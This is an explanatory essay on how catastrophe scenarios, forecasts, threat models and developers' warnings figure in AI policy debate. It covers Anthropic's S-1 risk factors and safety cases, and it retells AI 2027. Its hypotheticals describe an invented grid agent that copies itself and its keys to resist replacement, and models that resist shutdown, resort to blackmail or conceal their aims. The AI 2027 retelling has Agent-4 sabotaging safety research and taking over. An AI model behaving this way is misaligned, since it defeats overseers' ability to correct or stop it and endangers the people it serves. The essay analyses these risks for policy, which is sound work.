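# Speculative scenarios in the policy debate on catastrophic AI risk

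## Catastrophe scenarios, developers' warnings and the question they raise

In the policy debate on artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophe scenario describes how the technology might one day cause harm on a very large scale. It sets out a possible chain of events, with causes and actors, for officials or the public to consider. For years most policy arguments about AI catastrophe relied on such scenarios, mainly because no AI catastrophe had happened and there was little else to cite.

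Since 2023 the debate has also included public warnings from frontier developers that AI could cause a catastrophe or end the human species. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The two that matter most here are OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. Chief executives and researchers at both companies have given such warnings, and in October 2026 Anthropic also included one in a document for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees American share sales. The term "developer's warning" covers all of these statements, whether from a company, its leaders or its staff.

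A scenario and a warning can both alarm a legislator, but they give different information. People on every side of the debate also use "scenario" loosely to mean predictions, engineering analyses or role-plays, so it helps to distinguish these uses.

### One invented accident, told four ways

The following made-up case is presented first as a scenario. In the spring of 2029, a company that runs the power grid of three American states assigns an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to maintain its control software. The company instructs the agent to keep the service running without interruption. In June, the engineers schedule the agent's replacement. The agent reads the schedule, works out that the changeover will interrupt the service, and stores copies of itself and its access keys among the backups. When the engineers switch it off in July, a copy starts up from the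 backups and changes the passwords. To remove it, the engineers have to shut down the whole grid for nine days during a heatwave, and several hundred people die.

The preceding paragraph is a scenario, a description of future events, with causes and actors, that its author presents as possible but not necessarily likely. Readers can question whether each step follows from the last. Here, they might ask why the agent could write to the backups at all, or why nobody kept a manual switch.

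A forecast leaves out the story and states how probable an event is, or when it will happen, in a form that others can later score. For example, a forecaster might give a 2% chance that, before 1 January 2031, an AI system will keep the operators of an American power grid from switching it off for more than 24 hours. The event and the deadline are specific enough for others to check the result. The Brier score, a common scoring method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 2% forecast scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 if the event does not happen and (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 if it does. A single result proves little about the forecaster, so scorers want many. The forecast also covers every way the operators could be locked out, while the scenario covers only one. If 2% is right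 for the event, the scenario, with its June schedule and heatwave, must be less probable than that, and probably far less.

The engineer's version is a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where somebody could block them. In this case, an agent has administrator access and an instruction it could not carry out if it were shut down. It learns that it will be replaced, copies its keys, restarts and locks out the staff. Engineers can keep the maintenance calendar off any system the agent reads and hold the keys in hardware that does not allow copying. They can also search the backups before the changeover, and keep a manual switch at every substation in case all the other measures fail. The threat model leaves out the heatwave, the deaths and the year, and it applies to any grid with the same weaknesses. A regulator could turn the list of blocks into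 a rule with little rewriting.

In a tabletop exercise, half a dozen participants play the grid company, the AI developer, the federal energy regulator, a state governor, a hospital network and the press. A facilitator announces that it is 9 July, the temperature is 38 degrees, and the engineers cannot log in. The players spend an afternoon making decisions, and after each one the facilitator tells them what happens next. Participants learn more about themselves than about the agent. They may discover, for example, that the governor and the regulator each thought the other had the power to order the blackout, and that they lost a day as a result.

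The forms overlap in practice. A tabletop exercise needs a starting scenario, a careful scenario is usually based on a threat model, and a forecaster can assign a probability to any single step. But an objection that is fair against one form may not apply to another. "You can't know that this will happen" is a serious objection to a forecaster who has claimed 90%. It is a much weaker objection to a threat model, because a precaution such as a lock can be worth its price even when nobody knows whether or when a burglar will come.

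### How large a harm, and who intends it

Two more distinctions run through the whole debate, and speakers blur both of them.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. The threshold is a convention, which laws set by number of deaths or amount of damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The invented blackout could count as a catastrophe but is far from existential, because the grid comes back, an inquiry follows and people change the rules. The distinction depends more on whether humanity can recover than on how many people die, so a harm can be existential without killing anyone. In *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer published in Hindustan Times, Sam Schechner describes a worry that some researchers call enfeeblement, in which people gradually cede control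 to machines until they can no longer define, or even understand, where they are heading. He separately classes cyberattacks that bring down power grids or financial systems as catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

The other distinction is between misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Schechner's example of misuse is a person who gets a capable AI to create novel viruses. His example of loss of control is a population of agents that copy and improve themselves, pursue their own goals and destroy humanity in the process. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, meaning that the system's goals ignore or conflict with human well-being. Many of the researchers who have issued warnings work on alignment,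 which is making a system's goals match what people want.

The same weapon can appear in scenarios of misuse and of loss of control. In one hypothetical that Hindustan Times retells, an AI system secretly spreads a biological weapon and sets it off with a chemical spray. People fear such weapons from terrorists, but this case is loss of control because nobody told the system to do harm. The difference matters to anyone drafting a rule, since checks on who may use a model would not prevent this kind of harm.

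Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes a similar division and adds a path that its reporters call the nightmare scenario, in which AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain, until the systems are too capable for their makers to control. The usual word for such systems is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, AI follows this path and exterminates humanity by the mid-2030s.

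### From a single sentence to a number

The record of developers' warnings effectively starts on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of three frontier developers, all signed it. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability for extinction, and proposes no remedy beyond treating the risk as a priority. People who otherwise disagreed could therefore sign it, which presumably helped in collecting signatures.

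At a summit that Axios held in Washington in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that destabilise society, existential threats and severe misuse, and he gave a 75% chance of a very good result. Extinction is only one of the bad outcomes this covers, but people tend to repeat the figure as if it were the only one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, whereas Axios keeps to his own words. Quoting the 25%, at least, as Amodei's odds of extinction overstates his claim. The published accounts also give no period for the estimate, so nobody can ever score its accuracy.

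Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested in a company blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that this would require developers elsewhere in the world to agree and someone to set up a means of enforcement. Anthropic said the purpose was to help societies deal with AI's "immense implications", a much milder phrase than "extinction".

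The next warnings came from employees, first in a staff letter in July 2026. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Indian Express quotes him as writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe" that it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios' count.

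Coxon was describing what his colleagues think, and they could be wrong about AI even if he described their views accurately. Within minutes, one of them backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." That estimate does not confirm Coxon's date, because it covers the period to 2036, while Coxon referred to the end of the decade, then about four years away. Axios reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

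The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal one, and Anthropic neither adopted nor disputed it in the reply quoted by The Indian Express. A company spokesperson said Anthropic would continue to test its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that it was interested in working with the industry on the pace of new releases.

In the same week Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could die if that happens. He gives no odds that this condition will hold, so comparing his warning with Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" doesn't show which of them is more pessimistic. He describes a path to losing control, a rapid cycle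 in which AI improves itself, and implies that the remedy is to solve alignment first.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised its programme in three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, says Amodei also warned that month that in six to twelve months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents that could seize control of the whole internet. Of the chief executives' warnings in this record, this one comes closest to a prediction that can be checked, and its period will have ended by September 2027. But the warning is only about what AI could do,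 and if nobody used the capability, there would be no evidence by which to judge it.

On 23 September Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council together. The Associated Press reported that they told the council AI could be a risk to all.

### The wording of Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had done so. The form lists "risk factors", things that could hurt an investor. Securities law requires the list, and a company can include an outcome without expecting it, as Reuters noted in CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*.

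In the sentence that made the news, Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems developed and operated without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly in the event of misuse, replication, weaponisation or a high degree of autonomy. Reuters had already found the phrase in a draft in September. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* relays Reuters' judgement that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product could lead to human extinction. Nolan reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization".

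Anthropic worded the sentence carefully. It used "or" to join two very different sizes of harm without choosing between them, and "if" to make the danger depend on a lack of safeguards, which it says it is working to supply. The blogger thezvi, who went through the filing closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up only briefly and only in the passive voice. He has a point about the grammar, because somebody would have to do the replicating and let the systems run with that much autonomy. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for both, but the sentence doesn't name it.

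Elsewhere in the risk factors, the company discusses both of the paths described above more concretely. On misuse, it lists malware, phishing, attacks on infrastructure and the design of biological weapons, and says that misuse in biology could do even greater harm than the AI-assisted cyberattacks that have already occurred. On loss of control, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or turn to blackmail to keep running. More autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan adds that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic expects its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

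Another scenario involves self-improvement. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour inside the company could therefore damage the work meant to catch it. Flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", in words quoted by CBS News. Development could also outpace the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard what it builds.

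Anthropic comes closest to stating the size of the harm when it writes that the loss from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. The focus on insurance is typical of risk factors, which describe harm to the business, so even the passages on runaway systems tend to turn to reputation, regulation and liability. One passage, for instance, notes that a serious accident with another company's model could hurt Anthropic's sales.

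The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The passages that reporters have quoted give no probability or date. The proposed remedy is limited to the company's own safeguards and a belief that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment". Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic has since amended the filing twice, on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on 10 November, when it added a price range.

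The table below compares the warnings whose wording is on record. A dash means the accounts cited above report nothing under that heading.

| Date | Who speaks | What they assert | Path | Period | Probability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Executives and scientists, jointly | AI carries a risk of extinction | – | – | – | Make it a global priority |
| Sept 2025 | Amodei, executive | Things could go "really, really badly" | Social breakdown, existential threats or misuse | – | 25% | – |
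| June 2026 | Anthropic, company | The world might benefit from a slowdown | – | – | – | Joint slowdown with enforcement |
| Sept 2026 | Coxon, departing employee | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | – | By the end of the decade | – | – |
| Sept 2026 | Hubinger, employee | AI could kill all humans | Superintelligence that nobody has a plan to control | Next decade | Over 10% | – |
| Sept 2026 | Christiano, OpenAI board member | Permanent loss of control, if alignment does not improve | Rapid self-improvement | – | – | More robust alignment first |
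| Sept 2026 | Amodei, executive | AI could be able to take over the internet | A swarm of agents | 6 to 12 months | – | Evaluators, industry coordination, global cooperation |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic, company | AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks" without safeguards | Misuse, replication, weaponisation, autonomy | – | – | The developers' own safety work |

The probabilities all come from individuals. As a company, Anthropic offers conditions and remedies but gives no probabilities. It is therefore false to say that Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at 10%, although one of its senior researchers does.

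OpenAI has no comparable public document. It filed for a share sale on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026), but it filed confidentially, so the SEC's staff can read the draft but the public cannot. In mid-November, Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* still had only selected figures from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had published full accounts. By 1 December OpenAI had postponed the sale to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, the public will not know whether its lawyers have written a sentence like Anthropic's.

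SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the only other owner of a frontier developer to have gone through the process. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May and listed in June. The filing devotes 38 pages to risk factors. In an earlier draft that Reuters saw, these included official investigations into sexualised images that xAI's chatbot had produced. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore the only one from a frontier developer that is known to mention existential risk, so the claim that "the companies say so in their filings" currently applies to just one company.

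### What the warnings leave open

The warnings fit the four forms to different degrees. Hubinger's is a forecast, with an event, a period and a probability, but it is hard to score. If the event happens, nobody will be left to score it, and if humanity survives to 2036, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, because he thought survival likely. Amodei's 25% resembles a forecast but lacks a defined event and an end date. Anthropic's risk factors contain the parts of a threat model, such as a system that conceals its objectives and a research process that depends on that system, but the quoted passages do not put the parts in order or identify where somebody could intervene.

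None of the warnings in the table is a scenario, because none describes how one event would lead to the next. A legislator who believes them all would know that something should be done, but not whether it should be a licence, an audit, a limit on what agents can access, a check on orders for synthetic DNA or a legal power to order a shutdown. Which of these would help depends on how the harm would come about, and each warning contains only a phrase or two about that.

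Invented stories are not necessarily the way to fill the gap. The developers' warnings may be reason enough to act, and ordinary regulators could work out the details as they do for other dangerous industries. Or a warning from an interested party and a story about the future may be equally poor foundations for a law. The dispute is over what a hypothetical account of the danger adds for rule-makers if the developers already state it themselves.

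## The view that developers' warnings are enough

A legislator who believes the developers' warnings may see no need for stories about how a catastrophe would unfold, since the law could simply require developers to prove that their systems are safe. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The version below combines points from several people, none of whom holds all of it.

1. Frontier developers and their staff warn that AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction, and they do so against their own commercial interest.
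2. People who admit that they are creating such a risk have to show that it is acceptably small before they go on. The public does not have to show that it is large.
3. A regulator can demand this proof without naming each way in which a system might fail, as regulators of medicines and aircraft do.
4. Nobody can describe in advance how a system far more capable than people would act, so scenarios would miss the dangers that matter most.
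5. A detailed story invites dispute over its details, and a refuted detail can pass for a refutation of the danger.

Conclusion: lawmakers can act on the warnings now by requiring proof of safety, and further scenarios would add little.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, accepts more of this view than anyone else. He takes the warnings seriously, wants developers to carry the burden of proof and doubts that people could foresee what a superintelligence would do. But he also describes paths to catastrophe when interviewers ask, so he does not count as a supporter of the view's conclusion. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published text to the view. It starts from chief executives' warnings and concludes that developers should carry the burden of proof, but it does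 not argue against scenarios. The premise about disputed details has no obvious author, though some campaigners proceed as if they accepted it. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI*, for example, goes straight from experts' warnings of extinction to a call to prohibit superintelligence.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Testers might spend three weeks with a new model and find nothing alarming, but be unable to say whether they would have noticed a hidden fault. The company releases the model if the public has to prove danger, but if the company has to prove safety, it holds the model back until somebody can explain why finding nothing in three weeks is good evidence that the model is safe.

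Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argue that the industry's own safety policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Policies that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities let a company keep building larger models until the tests find one. Miotti and Wasil would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer first gives positive evidence of safety.

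A developer's warning can shift the burden of justification because companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. When a company warns of those dangers at the risk of being regulated, its statement is better evidence than the same words from a campaigner. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says people should take the researchers' warnings "at face value". He paraphrases the companies as telling governments that their plan will quite likely kill everyone and asking to be stopped, and the governments as offering them tax breaks and data centres in reply. Sceptics regard the warnings as advertising, and if they are right, the warnings are not better evidence. If the warnings are sincere, the companies have to justify the risk under the ordinary rule that whoever imposes a risk on others must justify it.

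### A 10% risk next to a nuclear reactor

Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk from AI over the next decade starts at 10%. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo.

Take exactly 10%, and assume that the risk is the same every year. If the annual risk is p, humanity survives ten years with probability (1 − p)^10, which has to equal 0.9. So

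p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. The American benchmark for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail, is one event in 10,000 years of operating one reactor, or 0.01% a year. The AI figure is roughly a hundred times as high.

The benchmark exists, but it is weaker than people who cite it tend to think. Wasil and colleagues write that reactor designs must meet it, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) repeats the claim. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997), the commission approved the number in 1990 as a "subsidiary benchmark". It intended its staff to use the number when examining regulations and other general matters, not when making decisions about particular plants. The commission (1998) also ranked the benchmark below its health objectives. Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that one of these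 objectives limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. Miotti and Wasil treat the 0.1% as a limit on the chance that a reactor raises cancer risks nearby, which is a different quantity.

The comparison is also mismatched, because the benchmark applies to a single reactor while Hubinger's estimate covers all AI everywhere. If each reactor only just met the benchmark, a fleet of a hundred, about the size of the American one, would have core damage about once a century on average. That is 1% a year, almost the same as the AI figure.

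So the factor of a hundred disappears when both sides count the whole industry, and the argument has to rest on the size of the harm. Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone alive, whereas core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant. About half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and official studies found no deaths from it.

Russell makes the comparison with a stricter standard, but his arithmetic is wrong. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he says that European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He adds that some AI companies claim a 10% to 20% risk of extinction, that engineers have told him 60% or 70%, and that the industry is therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing even 70% by one in 10 million gives only 7 million. He also compares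 an annual rate with a probability that has no stated period. Hubinger's estimate would give a ratio of about 105,000.

The view does not depend on an exact ratio. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk is still about 0.1% a year, and it is hard to think of any licensed activity with that chance of killing everyone.

### Proof without a list of failures

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously before they release a system, as the law already requires for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. The idea has spread since. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants frontier releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In mid-2026, Russell told the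 podcast host Nils Gilman that the White House had quietly begun to discuss a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's with the leading companies (Gilman, *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*).

Medicines are the best example in support of this view. In a typical trial, some patients get the drug and others a placebo, and researchers record the deaths and serious illnesses in both groups. If more people fall ill on the drug, the trial reveals the harm even if nobody had imagined the mechanism, so a regulator can learn that a sleeping pill damages the liver without having predicted it.

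But a drug trial only works if the harm falls on a limited number of volunteers and the researchers can stop. Superintelligence could affect everyone on Earth, which would leave no control group. A drug also has the same effects inside and outside a trial, but an AI system might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes do so.

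Aviation is a poor example, because engineers and regulators do name failures, such as bird strikes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York (2026), describes the bird test as one of many steps in an argument that covers the whole life of the aircraft. According to the paper, a plane is safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm at each stage of its design, which is a much stronger reason than the fact that test planes did not crash.

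Russell concedes part of this point. In his Senate statement, he says that "safe" is too general and ill-defined as a requirement. He therefore proposes that developers at least prove that their systems will not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified national security information or defame real people. He adds that these proofs would be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

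Each item on Russell's list describes a way to fail, but in much less detail than a scenario would. A rule against self-copying would apply to the invented grid agent as soon as it stored copies of itself among the backups. Russell presumably drew on scenarios to arrive at this rule, though, since the same statement refers senators to a literature full of scenarios in which humans lose control of machines.

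### What chimpanzees can foresee

In his best-known argument against relying on scenarios, Russell compares people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing humans. He told AFP that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out probably could not give all the right answers, since they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons, for instance. A regulator who guarded against every danger on a list could therefore still be badly wrong about how safe people were. As another reason for pessimism, Russell told NDTV that an AI system that expected governments to shut it down after an accident would have no incentive to cause one they could recover from, so any catastrophe it planned would be irreversible.

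In both interviews Russell describes some possibilities anyway. AI systems could turn Americans and Chinese against each other and fake the signals of a missile attack. They could persuade terrorists to make a pathogen, and supply the expertise that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They could use the laboratories, factories and robots that people put under their control, or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. When Gilman asked for an example of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, Russell suggested an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that brings down a national power grid or freezes a country's finances for weeks.

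The chimpanzee argument shows only that any list will be incomplete, so there is no contradiction here. Humans threaten real chimpanzees mainly through hunting, clearing forests and spreading disease, for example, and a chimpanzee can at least see a hunter. A plan against hunters would be worth having even if it overlooked nuclear weapons.

The argument also covers only systems far more capable than people. Russell told AFP that the existential fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. Terrorists are no cleverer than the officials who try to stop them, so officials can describe much of what terrorists might do with a capable model.

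A bigger problem for this view is that the chimpanzee argument undermines its demand for proof. If nobody can say how a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, developers can't prove it safe by ruling out each possible way. Miotti and Wasil admit that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they do, requiring proof that a superintelligence is safe amounts to banning it. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should then defend their proposal as a ban.

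Critics can also dispute a scenario's details. A critic of the grid story can point out that no sensible company lets an agent write to its backups. This rules out only one path to harm, but at a committee hearing it could easily sound as if the danger had gone. A bare warning avoids this problem because it has no details to dispute, but that also leaves engineers with nothing to correct.

### One set of warnings, several remedies

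The main objection to the view is that the warnings are compatible with almost any policy, and people have cited them in support of very different ones. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted AI developers' admissions as his reason for seeking a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development, Common Dreams reports. JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen cited the same warnings and complained that the United States had no safety standards for AI companies and no agency able to investigate serious incidents. In July more than 1,000 tech employees, including Amodei, had asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to Prothom Alo.

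Yet Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have all given warnings, signed the White House accord in September, which relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by December Congress had no clear consensus on what a law should contain. Proposals included independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", while a new campaign group called for a halt to all frontier development.

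Supporters can reply that requiring proof of safety is the natural default because the delay it causes depends on how hard safety is to prove. A company that can prove its model safe may sell it. If the proof takes two years, development slows down by two years, and if nobody can produce one, the effect is a ban. Audits can also be used to check the proof. Russell argues similarly about Amodei's proposal to slow down, which he compares to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would prefer a barrier across the track that opens once the developer has demonstrated the necessary safety properties.

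This is a good reply, and it rules out some policies. A voluntary audit, for example, cannot satisfy anyone who thinks developers must prove safety first. But the reply does not settle when the barrier should apply. Russell's statement puts it before release, whereas Miotti and Wasil put it before the development of any sufficiently large model. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so a barrier at release would have come too late. The choice between the two positions again depends on how the harm would occur.

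Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Wasil and colleagues leave this to regulators, who would name categories of risk and set a limit for each. Their examples include a 1 in 100,000 chance of a widespread loss of control and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an economic shock. They stress that the numbers are only illustrations, and they don't specify a period for them. If the first limit covered a decade, Hubinger's estimate would be ten thousand times higher.

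British safety law often uses a different test, under which a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop adding precautions when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. Feakins and colleagues point out that an existential catastrophe would seem to count as infinitely severe. If the test were taken literally, no cost would be disproportionate, and a company would have to keep adding precautions indefinitely, even against the most far-fetched path to extinction. They conclude that developers need rigorous risk assessment for the specific context, which again means looking at particular paths.

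### Whether a safety case can do without scenarios

A proof of safety usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety management always begins by describing the system and its setting and looking for hazards and hazardous events. They treat a hazardous event as roughly equivalent to what AI researchers call a threat model.

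Their own sketch of a safety case shows why the search has to come first, since a developer can't gather evidence about hazards that nobody has named. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. No experiment could support that claim directly, so they divide it into claims about two hazards. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers would reject. The other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer has to show that it has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

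The nuclear industry, which supporters of the view often cite, has the same need. The US regulator's new licensing framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, replaces fixed design requirements with general safety objectives. Applicants still have to present a defensible safety case, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rule is also still based on "licensing-basis events" that could affect a plant, and it sets a maximum radiation dose for them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

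Even an estimate of core damage frequency is built from scenarios. Engineers take a mishap, such as the loss of outside power, estimate how often it happens and multiply by the chance that each backup fails. Suppose the power fails once in 20 years, the emergency generators fail one time in 100 and the last pump fails one time in 50. This sequence then causes core damage 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 times a year. The estimate for the reactor is the sum over all the sequences that engineers have thought of, and ten like this one would reach the benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

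A safety case without scenarios would have to rest on knowledge of the system's aims. Wasil and colleagues describe a possible test in which developers receive a set of models that behave identically, although some follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developers must identify these deceptive models using tools that examine a model's internal workings. A company that reliably passed such tests could argue that its model has no harmful aims, and would not need to list what a model with such aims might do. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from this research that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The method also would not address misuse, where the harmful aims are the user's.

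A threat model, which can be a few lines long, is enough to write a safety case without a story that has characters and dates. The view is right that regulators don't need scenarios in this narrow sense, but they do need some account of how things go wrong, and it is wrong to suppose otherwise.

Judging a safety case is harder than writing one, because the reader has to notice what is missing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that developers look for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and that their safety frameworks describe no systematic method. The paper recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and work out the "loss scenarios" that could make it so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*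 (2025) scored one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks, because that framework had no procedure for finding them before deployment.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for the safety case, but adds that governments must build the capacity to evaluate the industry's claims. To do this, governments need an independent idea of what could go wrong. Otherwise, companies choose which dangers their safety cases address, and regulators can check only those.

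## The view that policy still needs scenarios

A rule has to state which companies it binds, what they have to do and when, and who checks that they comply. People who think policy still needs scenarios argue that drafters can't decide these details from a warning that names only an outcome, and that they need an account of how the harm would come about.

A threat model supplies part of that account and may be all an engineer needs for a safety case. The argument for a full scenario is that policy also has to account for how people react. When a government forbids something, companies look for ways around it, foreign rivals speed up or slow down, and officials come under pressure to make exceptions. The threat model for the invented grid agent lists the places where engineers could stop it, but a legislator could not learn from it whether the power company would pay for the extra switches,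 or what the governor would do on the third day of a blackout. To work that out, somebody has to put the events in order and ask at each step what everyone involved would do next.

### The story of AI 2027

The best-known attempt to do this for AI as a whole is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance.

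The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the successor, Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September Agent-4 does most of the research, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

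Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks but did not distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty, so Agent-4 develops its own goals. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise disturbs their workings. This suggests that Agent-4 has been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to switch it off, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company managers to decide whether to go on.

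In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues. AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is less capable, but people can follow its reasoning in English. To protect the American lead, the president effectively closes five rival projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Humanity survives, but ten to twenty executives and officials now control the world's most powerful technology.

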